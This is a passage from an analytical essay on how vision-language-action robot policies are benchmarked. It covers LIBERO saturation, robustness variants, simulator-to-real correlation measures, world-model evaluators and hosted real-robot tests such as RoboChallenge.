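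Choi and colleagues found these errors by comparing the intermediate numbers in their program with those in the original code. Once the settings matched, all six policies they tested on LIBERO came within about two points of the published scores. On another simulated benchmark, two policies still scored six and eight points below the published results. So laboratories can largely solve the software problem by publishing their code and checkpoints. *ArmnetBench v0.1* comes with both, but a laboratory that downloads them still has to reproduce the benchmark's cameras, lighting and worn medicine carton.

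### What 582 papers report

*The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a June preprint that has not been peer reviewed, surveys how researchers test these models. The team behind it collected papers from public lists, Hugging Face's daily selection of recent work, and Google Scholar searches for relevant terms and benchmark names. They screened the papers by hand, merged different versions of the same work, and removed papers that did not test a policy in an environment that responds to its actions. This left 582 papers from January 2023 to May 2026.

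Of these, 98.3% report a success rate, and the survey classes 57.9% as using it as their only main metric. Its detailed table defines that group as papers that give success rates but no figures for speed, safety or statistical uncertainty, so some of them may also give partial credit. Only 16.7% give confidence intervals or something similar, such as standard deviations or significance tests, so the share with actual confidence intervals may be lower. The broader share fell from 33% in 2023 to 11% in 2025, and was 20% in the first five months of 2026.

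Many of the real-robot studies ran only 10 to 20 trials per task, enough to detect only large differences. Most also used their own hardware, objects, scenes, reset procedures and success criteria. The sample may favour papers that attracted attention, and the authors say they may have undercounted companies' private set-ups. Still, a plot of these papers' success rates by date would reflect differences between laboratories as well as changes in policies.

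In principle, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index could correct for this. It would treat each laboratory's set-up as a separate benchmark with its own difficulty, and link the set-ups through policies that several laboratories had tested. But few policies are tested on more than one benchmark, even in simulation, where testing takes little effort. Choi and colleagues collected published results for more than 500 models on 17 simulated benchmarks, and 81% of the models had a score on only one. Reversed rankings like those of X-VLA and π0.5 would also be a problem, because the index gives each model a single number.

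### Closed systems and demonstration videos

Outsiders can't repeat a test if they can't run the policy. Choi and colleagues could check scores only where developers had published a checkpoint, and four of the six policies they examined had no checkpoint for at least one of the three benchmarks. Commercial results can be even harder to check. To verify Google DeepMind's 96% score for sorting parts at Mercedes-Benz, an outside researcher would need access to both the model and the production lines.

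A company can let others test its model over a network without releasing it, but the testers then have to trust the company about what they are testing. In *RoboChallenge*, each policy runs on the submitting team's own computer. Yakefu and colleagues say they can't check whether the team is running the policy it named, or even whether a person is secretly steering the robot.

For many commercial robots, the public evidence is mostly video. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* contrasts popular clips of robots dancing, kickboxing and doing parkour with the lack of robots that can do ordinary chores. A robot that can repeat a routine on a flat floor may not be able to handle a slippery staircase.

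A video of a chore is better evidence, but it usually doesn't show how many attempts the robot needed. If a robot succeeds 20% of the time and a company films ten attempts, it has an 89% chance of recording at least one success. Played at four times normal speed, three minutes of folding take 45 seconds, and a cut can hide a dropped shirt or a person who puts it back. Viewers also may not be able to tell whether the robot is acting on its own or a person is controlling it from a distance, which is called teleoperation. Viewers could calculate a success rate from an uncut video that shows every attempt at normal speed, but only for a scene that the company chose.

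### Are varied set-ups a better test?

Laboratories arguably should not try to match each other so closely. Yakefu and colleagues argue that a robot ought to cope with small changes in light and camera position, and they deliberately leave some of this variation in their tests. No buyer's kitchen will match a laboratory's table, so for most buyers a policy that succeeds 70% of the time in any kitchen is more useful than one that scores 95% on a single table and 30% elsewhere. Testing transfer, which is success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data, requires varied set-ups.

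I think this is right about what a test should measure, but it does not make the existing scores comparable.

If each laboratory tests only its own policy in its own room, nobody can tell whether a better result comes from a better policy or an easier room. To compare policies, laboratories would have to test several of them across the same variety of rooms, cameras and objects, choose these conditions from a stated range, and record them. To measure a trend, they would also have to keep that range the same from year to year.

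The test would need many set-ups as well as many trials, because trials in one room have a lot in common. Cui and colleagues had the same problem with trials of the same task. Treating their 168,000 trials at the middle level as independent gave a 95% interval of 76.5% to 76.9%. Allowing for the similarity of trials within a task made the interval about twelve times as wide, 74.2% to 78.9%. Similarly, a thousand trials in one kitchen give little information about other kitchens.

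Yakefu and colleagues also offer evidence that the remaining variation does little harm. When they altered the background of a camera image or covered parts of it, the policies' outputs barely changed. But they compared outputs for an image from a single run, not success over whole tasks. The drops in *LIBERO-RIG* show that moving the camera can do far more harm.

*Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) uses a shared random number, or seed, to determine each scene, so that any laboratory can build the same series of varied scenes. The team tried this in laboratories in two countries, with two mobile robots, a Hello Robot Stretch 3 and a Boston Dynamics Spot. The robots also ran different, though related, software, so a gap between their scores would not show whether the hardware or the software was responsible. One researcher built the scenes in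 both laboratories, so the test did not establish whether two people working from the same seed would build the same scene.

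## What do near-perfect scores in simulation mean?

A simulator removes most of the obstacles to comparing robots. The arm, cameras, objects and lighting are defined in files, so every laboratory can run the same test, and a computer can reset the scene and judge the result thousands of times without anyone watching. According to *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models*, three simulated benchmarks, LIBERO, SimplerEnv and CALVIN, account for more than 70% of the papers that test VLAs in simulation. On LIBERO, the best policies now succeed in almost every trial.

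### How LIBERO works

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, created 130 tasks for a simulated robot arm. For each task, people steered the arm by hand to record 50 successful demonstrations. Papers on VLAs usually report results on four suites of ten tasks each:

- **Spatial:** The robot always puts a bowl on a plate, but there are two identical bowls, and the instruction specifies one by its location.
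- **Object:** The robot picks up a different object in each task, such as a bottle of salad dressing, and puts it in a basket.
- **Goal:** The objects and their layout stay the same, and only the goal changes.
- **Long:** Each task takes several steps. These ten tasks come from a larger suite of 100.

A short file defines each task. In one example, the instruction is to open the top drawer of a cabinet and put the bowl in it. The bowl's starting position varies within a square 5 cm wide, and the cabinet's within a square 2 cm wide. The bowl always faces the same way. The tests use a fixed set of starting scenes drawn from such ranges. The file also defines success as the drawer being open with the bowl inside it. The simulator checks for this as the arm moves and ends the trial when it happens. A policy typically gets 50 trials per task, or 2,000 over the four suites.

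The test tasks are therefore the same as the training tasks, with objects a few centimetres from where they were in the demonstrations. This suited Liu and colleagues, who designed LIBERO to study lifelong learning, in which a policy learns tasks one after another. They wanted to measure how much the policy forgets and whether earlier tasks help with later ones. They did not design LIBERO to show whether a policy can handle an unfamiliar kitchen.

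### From 73% to 99%

In 2023, the best of the networks that Liu and colleagues trained on a whole suite at once scored about 83% on Spatial, 78% on Object, 82% on Goal and 48% on Long, an average of 73%. OpenVLA, released in 2024, averaged 76.5%, and its 2025 successor OpenVLA-OFT averaged 97.1%. *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* lists twelve recent models, and nine of them score between 98.0% and 99.1%. SimpleVLA-RL, a 2025 model, scored highest.

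Small gaps between these models are weak evidence of which is better. DiT4DiT scores 98.6% and X-VLA 98.1%, which over 2,000 trials would be 28 and 38 failures. Two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about one time in five. The gap between 98.1% and 99.1% is too large to be chance alone, but it could come from a single task, because each of the 40 tasks accounts for 2.5 points. A policy that fails half its trials on one task and none on the others scores 98.75%.

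Differences in how teams run the test can be just as large. Even when Choi and colleagues matched the settings, their reruns differed from the published scores by up to about two points, more than the whole spread among the nine leaders. Some teams train a separate copy of their policy for each of the four suites, while others use one copy for all of them. Liu and colleagues also kept whichever checkpoint did best in test trials, which tends to inflate the score.

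LIBERO is therefore saturated, and all twelve scores lie above the 90% limit that Epoch AI sets for an informative score.

### What happens when the scene changes

Two extensions of LIBERO test whether policies still succeed when the scene differs more from the demonstrations. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, made five kinds of change:

1. They altered the colour, texture or size of objects.
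2. They moved objects to new starting positions.
3. They reworded the instruction without changing its meaning.
4. They changed the task itself, for instance by giving the robot a different target.
5. They changed the background or lighting.

The team tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, all of which score above 90% on the standard benchmark in its tests, with 50 trials per task. (OpenVLA's score is higher than the 76.5% above, probably because of differences in training or testing.)

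Moving the objects or changing the task cut success rates to zero or close to it. The exception was π0.5, which succeeded in 38% of trials on the Goal suite with moved objects, where OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded. Changes to the objects' appearance, the wording and the background lowered success rates less, and the effect varied between models and suites. The drop from over 90% to 0.0% reported in the abstract therefore describes the worst cases.

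*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test, with 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks. The variants change the layout of the objects, the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting position, the instruction, the lighting, the background, or the amount of noise in the images. The table shows five of the models' results, both overall and for three of these kinds of change.

| Policy | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus, all changes | Camera | Arm's starting position | Lighting |
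|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 15.6% | 0.8% | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 61.6% | 65.1% | 21.6% | 73.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 53.6% | 13.8% | 6.0% | 85.0% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 42.9% | 1.8% | 46.2% | 69.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.6% | 56.4% | 31.9% | 88.7% |

A policy's LIBERO score is a poor guide to how well it performs under these changes. π0 scores almost nine points higher than π0-FAST on LIBERO but eight points lower on LIBERO-Plus. Six of the ten models that Fei and colleagues tested score between 94% and 98% on LIBERO but between 43% and 70% on LIBERO-Plus.

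Some changes are large, such as moving the camera up to twice as far away or swinging it around the scene by as much as 75°. Fei and colleagues also used their earlier results to filter and balance the variants, so an overall score applies to this particular mix and doesn't estimate how often a policy would fail after ordinary changes to a room. But most variants involve only one kind of change, while a new room usually differs in several ways at once. When the team combined pairs of changes, OpenVLA-OFT generally did worse than the separate effects would predict.

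Newer models do better, but the gap remains. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the VLA ABot-M0 in October 2026. The model succeeded in 96.75% of LIBERO trials (1,935 of 2,000) and, without further training, in 80.03% of the LIBERO-Plus variants (8,027 of 10,030). It therefore failed about six times as often on the variants.

### Have the policies memorised the layouts?

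Both teams argue that policies get high LIBERO scores largely by memorising. A policy that has seen 50 demonstrations with the salad dressing bottle in nearly the same place can learn to reach for that place without learning to find the bottle. The policy still succeeds because the test puts the bottle there too.

The results with moved objects support this explanation. Fei and colleagues tested two layout changes separately. For five models, including π0, adding unfamiliar objects to the table reduced success only slightly, but moving the target reduced it a lot. Zhou and colleagues saw arms reach for where the object had been in the demonstrations.

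Policies also appear to use the instruction less than their scores suggest. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate on the Object suite barely changed, a result that may have occurred because the scene alone was enough to identify the task. When they asked for a different object on the table, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot often still went for the original target. In 2023, Liu and colleagues had already found that replacing the instructions with labels such as "Task 5" made no significant difference on the Long suite.

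Zhou and colleagues' most striking examples are weaker evidence than the tomato sauce test, in which the robot had a correct object to pick up. When they removed the salad dressing, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood, and when they typed a meaningless string of letters as the instruction, it still fetched the bottle. But every demonstration showed the arm doing a task, so the policy had no examples of refusing or waiting.

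Despite this memorisation, the policies do respond to camera images, at least near the positions they were trained on. When Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera, success fell to nearly zero, but when they blacked out only the main camera and left the one on the wrist, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials. When the camera is moved, a policy could also fail because it converts the bottle's position in the image into the wrong movement, even if it recognises the bottle from the new angle.

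More varied training helps with some of these problems. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes, and its LIBERO-Plus score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. On tests with a moved camera, the score rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but on tests with a new starting position for the arm, it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a different approach, a policy that expresses movements relative to what it currently observes instead of in fixed coordinates. That model scored 66.0% with a new starting position, compared with 46.2% for the best model in Fei and colleagues' original comparison.

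### Harder simulated tasks

Other simulated benchmarks require longer tasks or more varied skills than those with near-perfect scores, and on some of them the best policies still fail most of the time.

CALVIN tests whether a robot can carry out five instructions in a row, starting each one with the scene as the previous one left it. The score is the average number completed before the first failure. The two best models in *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* average 4.78 out of 5. If every instruction were equally hard, this would mean a success rate of about 98.5% on each, so CALVIN has little room left to show improvement either.

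RLBench has 100 tasks that test a wide range of short skills, such as stacking objects and operating simple mechanisms. Researchers often use a standard set of 18 tasks, with 100 demonstrations each. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the best average success rate on this set rose from about 48% in 2022 to 89.4% in January 2026, achieved by EquAct. That leaves less room for further improvement on the benchmark.

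BEHAVIOR-1K tests long household activities in simulated homes, where the robot has to move around as well as handle objects. Its 1,000 activities come from surveys that asked people what they wanted robots to do. In the benchmark's 2025 challenge, the winning team completed 12.4% of the tasks in full and scored about 26% with partial credit for the goals it met. The challenge took place in simulation, although Stanford HAI summarises the result as robots succeeding in only 12% of "real household tasks".

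RoboCasa, a suite of everyday kitchen tasks, falls between these extremes. As of May 2026, strong recent models scored roughly 40–55% on it, according to *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models*.

A robot can score low on a long task even if it has the individual skills. If a task has ten steps and the robot completes each one 81% of the time, it will complete the whole task only 12% of the time. Small improvements in each step can therefore raise the overall score steeply. At 95% per step, the same robot would complete the task 60% of the time.

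### Why a LIBERO curve is not a capability curve

A LIBERO score measures how reliably a policy can repeat tasks it has seen demonstrated, in almost the same scenes. Doing this reliably is still an accomplishment, because the policy has to grasp objects and correct its movements as it goes. The score is also a useful check on new software, since a policy that does badly under such favourable conditions probably has a fault. But the score is weak evidence of how well a policy handles unfamiliar layouts or instructions, and LIBERO, unlike some other simulators, was never calibrated to a particular physical robot.

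The best LIBERO scores rose from 73% in 2023 to 99% in 2025 and then leveled off. Results on LIBERO-Plus show that robots were not close to mastering tabletop work, and that they kept improving after LIBERO scores stopped rising. OpenVLA-OFT, which scored 97.1% on LIBERO, failed on three in ten of the LIBERO-Plus variants in 2025. A year later, ABot-M0 failed on only two in ten, although its LIBERO score was slightly lower.

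Switching to LIBERO-Plus would give scores some room to rise again, but perhaps not for long. The model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* already scores 98.3% under changed lighting. Teams can also raise their scores by training on the same kinds of change that the benchmark tests, as Fei and colleagues did. This makes policies more robust to those changes, but a curve of scores over time would then mix gains from better learning methods with gains from training data that more closely resembles the test.

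## When does a simulated score predict physical performance?

Since 2024, several teams have built simulators that, unlike LIBERO, imitate specific arms, cameras and tables. Most of these teams have checked the simulated scores against tests on real robots, and policies that do better in simulation generally do better in the real tests too. But the checks cover few policies and mostly rigid objects, and a simulator can rank policies correctly while giving success rates far from the real ones.

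### Why a simulated mug behaves differently

A physics simulator advances time in small steps. At each step, it approximates the forces on every object, the resulting motion, and what the robot's cameras would see.

Contact is hard to simulate accurately. Simulators usually replace objects' shapes with simpler ones, such as boxes, to check quickly whether they are touching. A mug handle made of a few blocks may catch a gripper's finger that would slide past a real handle. Whether the gripper then holds the mug depends on friction and on how the mug's weight is distributed, which take a lot of work to measure for every object. If the simulated friction is wrong, a good grasp can fail or a careless one can succeed.

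Soft objects are even harder to simulate. A simulator can represent a rigid mug's position and orientation with six numbers, but a towel can fold anywhere, so the simulator has to track many points on it and the contacts between them.

Sensors and timing also differ. Real cameras add noise and blur, and simulated shadows and reflections may differ slightly from those in the real images a policy was trained on. Many simulators pause while the policy computes its next movement, whereas a real mug may keep rolling. Real motors respond with a delay that the simulator has to imitate.

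*Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) cites performance drops of up to 24–30% when policies trained in simulation move to real robots. The simulators in this section are mostly used to test policies trained on real data, but the same mismatches between simulation and reality matter in both cases.

Simulator flaws affect navigation less than manipulation. A robot driving through a flat mostly has to avoid touching things, the walls and furniture stay where they are, and it can correct small steering errors as it goes. Developers can therefore scan a building and get a useful test environment. A robot arm has to touch things, and each touch changes the scene. If the gripper closes a few millimetres off, the mug may tip over, changing the rest of the trial. Even so, *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and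 colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which navigation policies trained in a simulator may have exploited its flaws.

### Two measures of agreement

To check a simulator, a team runs several policies both in the simulator and on real robots, and compares the two sets of scores. The Pearson correlation, r, measures how close the pairs of scores are to a straight line. If Rᵢ is policy i's real success rate, Sᵢ its simulated one, and R̄ and S̄ the averages over all policies, then

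r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √(Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² · Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²)

It is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, and around 0 when there is no linear relationship.

Li and colleagues proposed a second measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which depends on the order of the policies. If the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order, the size of the violation is the gap between their real success rates. If the order is right, the violation is zero. For each policy one takes the largest violation in which it is involved, and MMRV is the average of these over all N policies:

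MMRV = (1/N) · Σᵢ maxⱼ (|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if i and j are in the wrong order, otherwise 0)

Here is an invented example with three policies and two simulators.

| | Real robot | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80% | 35% | 65% |
| Policy B | 60% | 20% | 70% |
| Policy C | 30% | 5% | 30% |
| Pearson correlation | – | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| MMRV | – | 0 | 0.13 |
| Average error in the rate | – | 37 points | 8 points |

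For Simulator X, the real success rates differ from their average by +23.3, +3.3 and −26.7 points, and the simulated rates differ from theirs by +15, 0 and −15. The products of these pairs add up to 750, and the denominator is 755, so r is 0.99. MMRV is zero because the simulator ranks all three policies in the right order. But Policy A's simulated success rate is only 35%, far below its real rate of 80%.

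Simulator Y's rates are much closer to the real ones, but it wrongly ranks B above A. The real rates of A and B are 20 points apart, so each has a largest violation of 0.20. C has none, which gives an MMRV of 0.13. Simulator X would be more useful to a team choosing which policy to develop further, and Simulator Y to a buyer who wants to know how often the robot will fail.

If the real rates of A and B had been 80% and 78%, the same reversal would have given an MMRV of only 0.013. This weighting suits robot data because a two-point gap between real success rates is usually within the noise. Spearman's correlation, another common measure, uses only the ranks, so it is the same for both reversals. Small random differences can drastically change the Pearson correlation if all the policies are about equally good on the real robot.

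All these measures are unreliable with few policies. With four, a simulator that gave random scores would produce the correct order one time in 24. A Pearson correlation of 0.9 from five policies has a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 0.1 to 0.99.

### SIMPLER: a photograph as the background

Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, also known as SimplerEnv, to imitate two real set-ups, one with a Google robot and one with a small arm called WidowX. They wanted scenes realistic enough that a policy which did better on the real robot would also do better in simulation, and did not try to copy either set-up exactly.

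They corrected mismatches in movement and appearance between the simulation and the real setup. For movement, they replayed commands from real demonstrations in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the gripper followed nearly the same path as the real one. For appearance, they pasted a photograph of the real background behind the simulated arm and objects, and took the objects' surface textures from real images.

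In about 1,500 trials of several open-source policies, including RT-1-X and Octo, performance in SIMPLER's simulations correlated strongly with real performance. The simulations also reproduced some of the policies' weaknesses, such as their sensitivity to changes in the scene.

The pasted photograph only works if the camera stays still, which rules out the wrist cameras that most recent VLAs use. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that SIMPLER scores do not correlate strongly with the real performance of recent generalist policies, but it cites the paper that introduced OpenVLA for this and does not test SIMPLER itself. If the claim is right, the 2024 check no longer supports much of what researchers use SIMPLER for.

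### PolaRiS: rooms rebuilt from video

Jain and colleagues replaced the photograph with a three-dimensional copy of the scene, which a moving camera can view from any angle. To make one, a person does the following:

1. They film the scene for two to five minutes, with a printed board in view that fixes the scale.
2. Software reconstructs the scene as a large number of small coloured discs, a technique called Gaussian splatting. It also extracts solid surfaces for the physics simulator.
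3. A generative model turns photographs of each object into a three-dimensional object.
4. The person arranges the objects and the robot in the scene and defines success.

This takes less than 20 minutes of human work and usually less than an hour in total.

The resulting scenes look realistic, but they did not initially rank the policies reliably. The team therefore trained each policy a little more on a mixture of 90% real and 10% simulated data. The simulated data came from about 350 demonstrations in 15 other scenes, so the policies had not practised the test tasks. A few hundred training steps considerably improved the correlation between simulated and real performance, and the team settled on 1,000. Training for much longer weakened the correlation again. A PolaRiS score therefore depends partly on how the laboratory does this extra training.

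The team tested four VLA policies (π0, π0-FAST, π0.5 and one based on the image-and-text model PaliGemma) in six scenes, with at least 480 real trials in total. Each policy got 20 real trials and 50 simulated ones per scene, with partial credit for completed steps. The correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.9 over the six scenes and was 0.81 in the worst. The team also tested the policies on LIBERO tasks, where nearly all scored between 90% and 95% even though some did well and others badly on the real robot.

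An average of 0.9 is good evidence that PolaRiS scores separate strong policies from weak ones in such scenes. But the six scenes are not six independent checks, because the same few policies appear in all of them.

Jain and colleagues also investigated why the policies did worse in simulation before the extra training. They ran π0-FAST with real camera images while the real arm moved to joint positions calculated by the simulator, and its performance did not drop. When they gave it simulated images and used the real arm's movements to drive the simulated arm, performance dropped by about 25% across three tasks. They concluded that appearance was the main problem.

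The experiment is less conclusive about contact. The first result shows that the simulator moved the arm accurately, but switching from real to simulated images also meant that the gripper touched simulated objects instead of real ones. The 25% drop could therefore come from the images, the simulated grasps, or both.

The six tasks also don't depend much on simulating contact accurately. In one, the robot is told to scrub a frying pan with a sponge but gets full marks for moving the sponge into the pan. Jain and colleagues say that soft objects and complex contact remain difficult for current simulators, and that PolaRiS does not entirely replace real tests.

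### RoboLab: four policies in the right order

*RoboLab*, the simulated benchmark from NVIDIA that found policies largely unaffected by lighting, has 120 pick-and-place tasks. It tests policies trained on real data, with no further training in simulation. The team ran no real trials of its own and checked its scores against those from RoboArena, in which several laboratories compare policies on real robots.

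Four policies had scores on both benchmarks. On *RoboLab*, π0.5 succeeded in 28.0% of trials, π0-FAST in 15.5%, π0 in 5.0% and the PaliGemma policy in 3.4%. RoboArena ranked them in the same order, so the Spearman correlation is 1.00. The Pearson correlation is only 0.68, but this may be weak evidence about the simulator, because RoboArena reports chess-style ratings instead of success rates, and the two scales need not be linearly related.

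Ranking four policies in the right order is modest evidence. π0 succeeded in 60 of its 1,200 trials and the PaliGemma policy in 41 of its 1,200, a difference that could be chance. Jain and colleagues used the same four models, and PolaRiS scores also agree closely with RoboArena, with a correlation of 0.98. Because the policies are the same, the two simulators' results support each other less than results from different policies would. *RoboLab* did not pair its tasks with real copies, so this comparison cannot show whether a policy that fails a particular simulated task would also fail it on a real table.

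### X2Real: the same score for different reasons

X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) gives a headline correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real performance. The company ran one policy on eight tasks, both on a real robot and in a simulated copy of each scene. The correlation measures whether tasks that are hard for this policy in reality are also hard in simulation. It does not show whether a better policy would get a higher simulated score.

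The 0.84 correlation is for scores with partial credit, and the correlation for success rates was 0.74. On five general tasks, such as putting fruit in a basket, the correlations were 0.99 with partial credit and 0.96 for success rates. The other three tasks required precision, and the policy did much worse on them in simulation. It put a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf in 70% of real trials and in none of the simulated ones. When a simulated attempt went wrong, the legs of the glasses could fold, and the policy could not handle folded glasses.

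A policy can behave differently in simulation and on a real robot even when its success rates are similar. The policy put a spoon into a bowl in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones. The real robot picked up the spoon on the first try. In one simulated success that X Square Robot describes, the robot needed about ten tries, and the company saw repeated attempts in nearly every simulated trial. Under RoboChallenge's limit of four failed retries in a row, many simulated successes would probably have counted as failures.

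These problems remained even though X Square Robot had replayed recorded movements to match the simulated arm's motion to the real arm's within millimetres. It notes that the settings that best reproduce a path may not be best for handling objects, because contact adds forces that the recordings do not capture.

The company's check also does not fully apply to its benchmark results. It compared simulation with reality using a policy with no simulated training data, but for the benchmark it fine-tuned four policies on demonstrations recorded in the simulator. After that fine-tuning, placing the glasses on the shelf was among the tasks with the stronger results. A policy trained this way can learn how simulated glasses behave, so its score may rise without any improvement on a real robot.

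### Video models in place of physics

Some teams have replaced the physics simulator with a world model, a neural network trained largely on video. It takes the current camera image and the robot's next movement and generates the image that should follow. The policy responds with another movement, and the process repeats until a person or another model judges whether the task succeeded. The network has to learn from its videos how mugs slip and towels fold, instead of relying on people to specify friction and build three-dimensional models of objects.

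*RoboWorld* (2026) ran eight policies in a world model, starting from the opening camera images of RoboArena trials, and used the language model GPT-4o to score them. The scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with the real leaderboard. The comparison took about 100 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, and used no robot. Eight policies provide better evidence than four, and this is one of the closest matches any simulator has achieved.

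*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) compared policies' scores in a world model and on a real robot across four tasks, starting each policy from the same 20 arrangements in both. The scores correlated strongly on all four tasks, though on three of them policies tended to score slightly higher in the world model. The starting arrangements came from the same range as the world model's training data, which made accurate predictions easier.

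Results were worse when Jain and colleagues tried an open-source world model called Ctrl-World on their six scenes. The model often generated false images while the gripper was handling objects. The resulting scores had an MMRV of 0.22, which means that for the average policy, the worst misranking involved a gap of 22 points in physical performance.

A world model may also become less accurate as policies improve. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested this with eight versions of OpenVLA-OFT, using the LIBERO simulator in place of a real robot as the standard of truth. The team compared its own world model with a version of a public video model, Wan2.2, fine-tuned on LIBERO data. The Wan2.2 model underestimated the three strongest policies most:

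| Success rate in the LIBERO simulator | Success rate in the Wan2.2 world model |
|---|---|
| 79.0% | 67.0% |
| 82.0% | 69.3% |
| 85.0% | 66.7% |

The best policy of the three therefore looked like the worst. Over all eight policies, the Pearson correlation was still 0.91, because the weak policies were easy to tell from the strong ones. The team's own world model stayed within seven points for every policy and ranked all eight correctly, so this error is avoidable. But developers most need to rank the best policies, and a high correlation over a wide range of policies does not guarantee that a simulator can do that.

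### From a ranking to a trend

A simulator that ranked policies correctly could measure progress only if it also stayed accurate for new policies and its scores could be converted into success rates on physical robots.

SIMPLER shows how soon a check on a simulator can become outdated. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that world models have the same problem. A model tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that encounters new situations or exploits an error in the model. Policies trained only on real data cannot learn a simulator's quirks directly, but a team that tries many versions and keeps whichever scores best in simulation may still choose one that benefits from those quirks.

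The best systems on the *RoboLab* leaderboard now score far higher than the four policies used to check it against RoboArena. In November 2026, NVIDIA listed 21 systems, and the best, AMP1, had a success rate of 86.0%. The best of the four policies had scored 28.0%, and 13 systems now score clearly higher. Many of them also work differently from those four. NVIDIA classes the top two as agentic language models, and some systems, including AMP1, use depth images, which record the distance to each point in the scene. If the simulated depth images are cleaner than those from a real depth camera, these systems have an advantage that they would partly lose on a physical robot. The rise from 28% to 86% probably includes a large real improvement, because the tasks are varied and the gap is so large. But the comparison with RoboArena doesn't show how much of the rise would carry over to physical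 robots.

A simulator can rank policies correctly and still misrepresent their rate of progress. Simulator X makes no ranking errors on the three invented policies, and its scores have a correlation of 0.99 with the real robot's. But suppose the policies appeared a year apart, with C first and A last. The success rate would rise by 15 points each year in Simulator X, which looks like steady progress, but by 30 points and then 20 on the real robot. Measuring progress by the odds of success, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, doesn't remove the discrepancy. On that scale, the second year's gain is about half the first year's in Simulator X and about four fifths on the real robot.

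One could try to correct this by fitting a line to the three pairs of scores and using it to convert simulated rates into real ones. The line is

real rate = 23.3% + 1.67 × simulated rate

The line works well for the three policies it was fitted to, but it would predict a real success rate of 123% for a policy that scored 60% in Simulator X. The true relationship must bend somewhere above Policy A's score, and data from weaker policies cannot show where.

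Yang and colleagues distinguish estimating a policy's real success rate from its simulated one from checking whether simulated and real rankings match. They propose using a policy's simulated score to calculate the probability that its real success rate exceeds a chosen threshold, but leave the experiments to future work. This calculation needs real trials of policies about as good as the one being evaluated. A forecaster using simulated scores to plot progress would therefore also have to test some of each year's best policies on real robots.

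## Can hosted robots and standard kits make results comparable?

Comparing this year's best policies with last year's on physical robots requires giving both the same test. Researchers can keep the robots in one place and let outside teams control them, or they can send every laboratory the same objects and instructions. They have tried versions of both for decades, and three recent projects have tried to fix the problems with earlier attempts.

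### Why earlier tests left no long series

In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, which the US military's research agency ran until 2015, robots drove a vehicle, turned valves and used tools in a mock disaster. In the Amazon Picking Challenge, which began the same year, robots picked products from warehouse shelves and stowed them. At each event, judges watched every team attempt the same tasks under the same conditions, so the results were comparable. But Chen, Kimble and colleagues (2026) point out in *ManipulationNet* that teams had to pay for hardware and travel to one place at a fixed time, and that nobody could easily recreate the conditions afterwards. As a result, a robot built five years later has no score that can be compared with the old ones.

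Standard object sets let laboratories run the same task without travelling. The YCB set, named after Yale, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, contains everyday objects with matching digital models, and the US standards institute NIST designed boards of small parts for robots to assemble. But if laboratories report their results only in papers and videos, readers can't tell whether they all followed the instructions and judged success in the same way.

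The HomeRobot competition at Meta, which tested only three of about 60 entries in a real apartment, had problems besides cost. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, the organisers spent much of their time fixing the simulator. The task was also very hard for learned policies, and a more conventional system that used a learned model to recognise objects won both stages. The essay's author now thinks the $25,000 robot was too expensive, and would choose one at less than a tenth of the price so that teams could test at home under written rules.

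Competitions have since grown. AGIBOT (2026), a robot maker, reports that 526 teams from 27 countries entered its contest, which ended with finalists running its G2 humanoid in Vienna. Open Robotics' *Competitions* lists an electronics assembly challenge with $180,000 in prizes. Such contests rank the teams of one year, but they do not measure how much robots have improved unless the organisers also run last year's winner on the new tasks.

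### RoboChallenge: controlling robots over the internet

RoboChallenge keeps its robots running at the organisers' site, so a team can enter at any time without travelling. The robotics company Dexmal built it with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. RoboChallenge opened in October 2025 with ten robots of four types: the single-armed UR5, Franka Panda and ARX-5, and the two-armed Cobot Magic Aloha.

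Yakefu and colleagues chose not to run other teams' policies on their own computers, because differences in software and chips make this hard to get right. A test works as follows:

1. The team downloads up to 1,000 demonstrations per task, fine-tunes its policy and requests a test. The wait is hours to days.
2. An employee sets out the objects.
3. The team's program asks for a view of the scene and receives time-stamped images, depth readings and the arm's joint angles.
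4. The policy computes the next movements on the team's computer. The program sends them to a queue, and the robot carries them out in order. The team can't take back a movement once it has sent it.
5. The program asks for new images, and the cycle repeats until the employee ends the trial and scores it.

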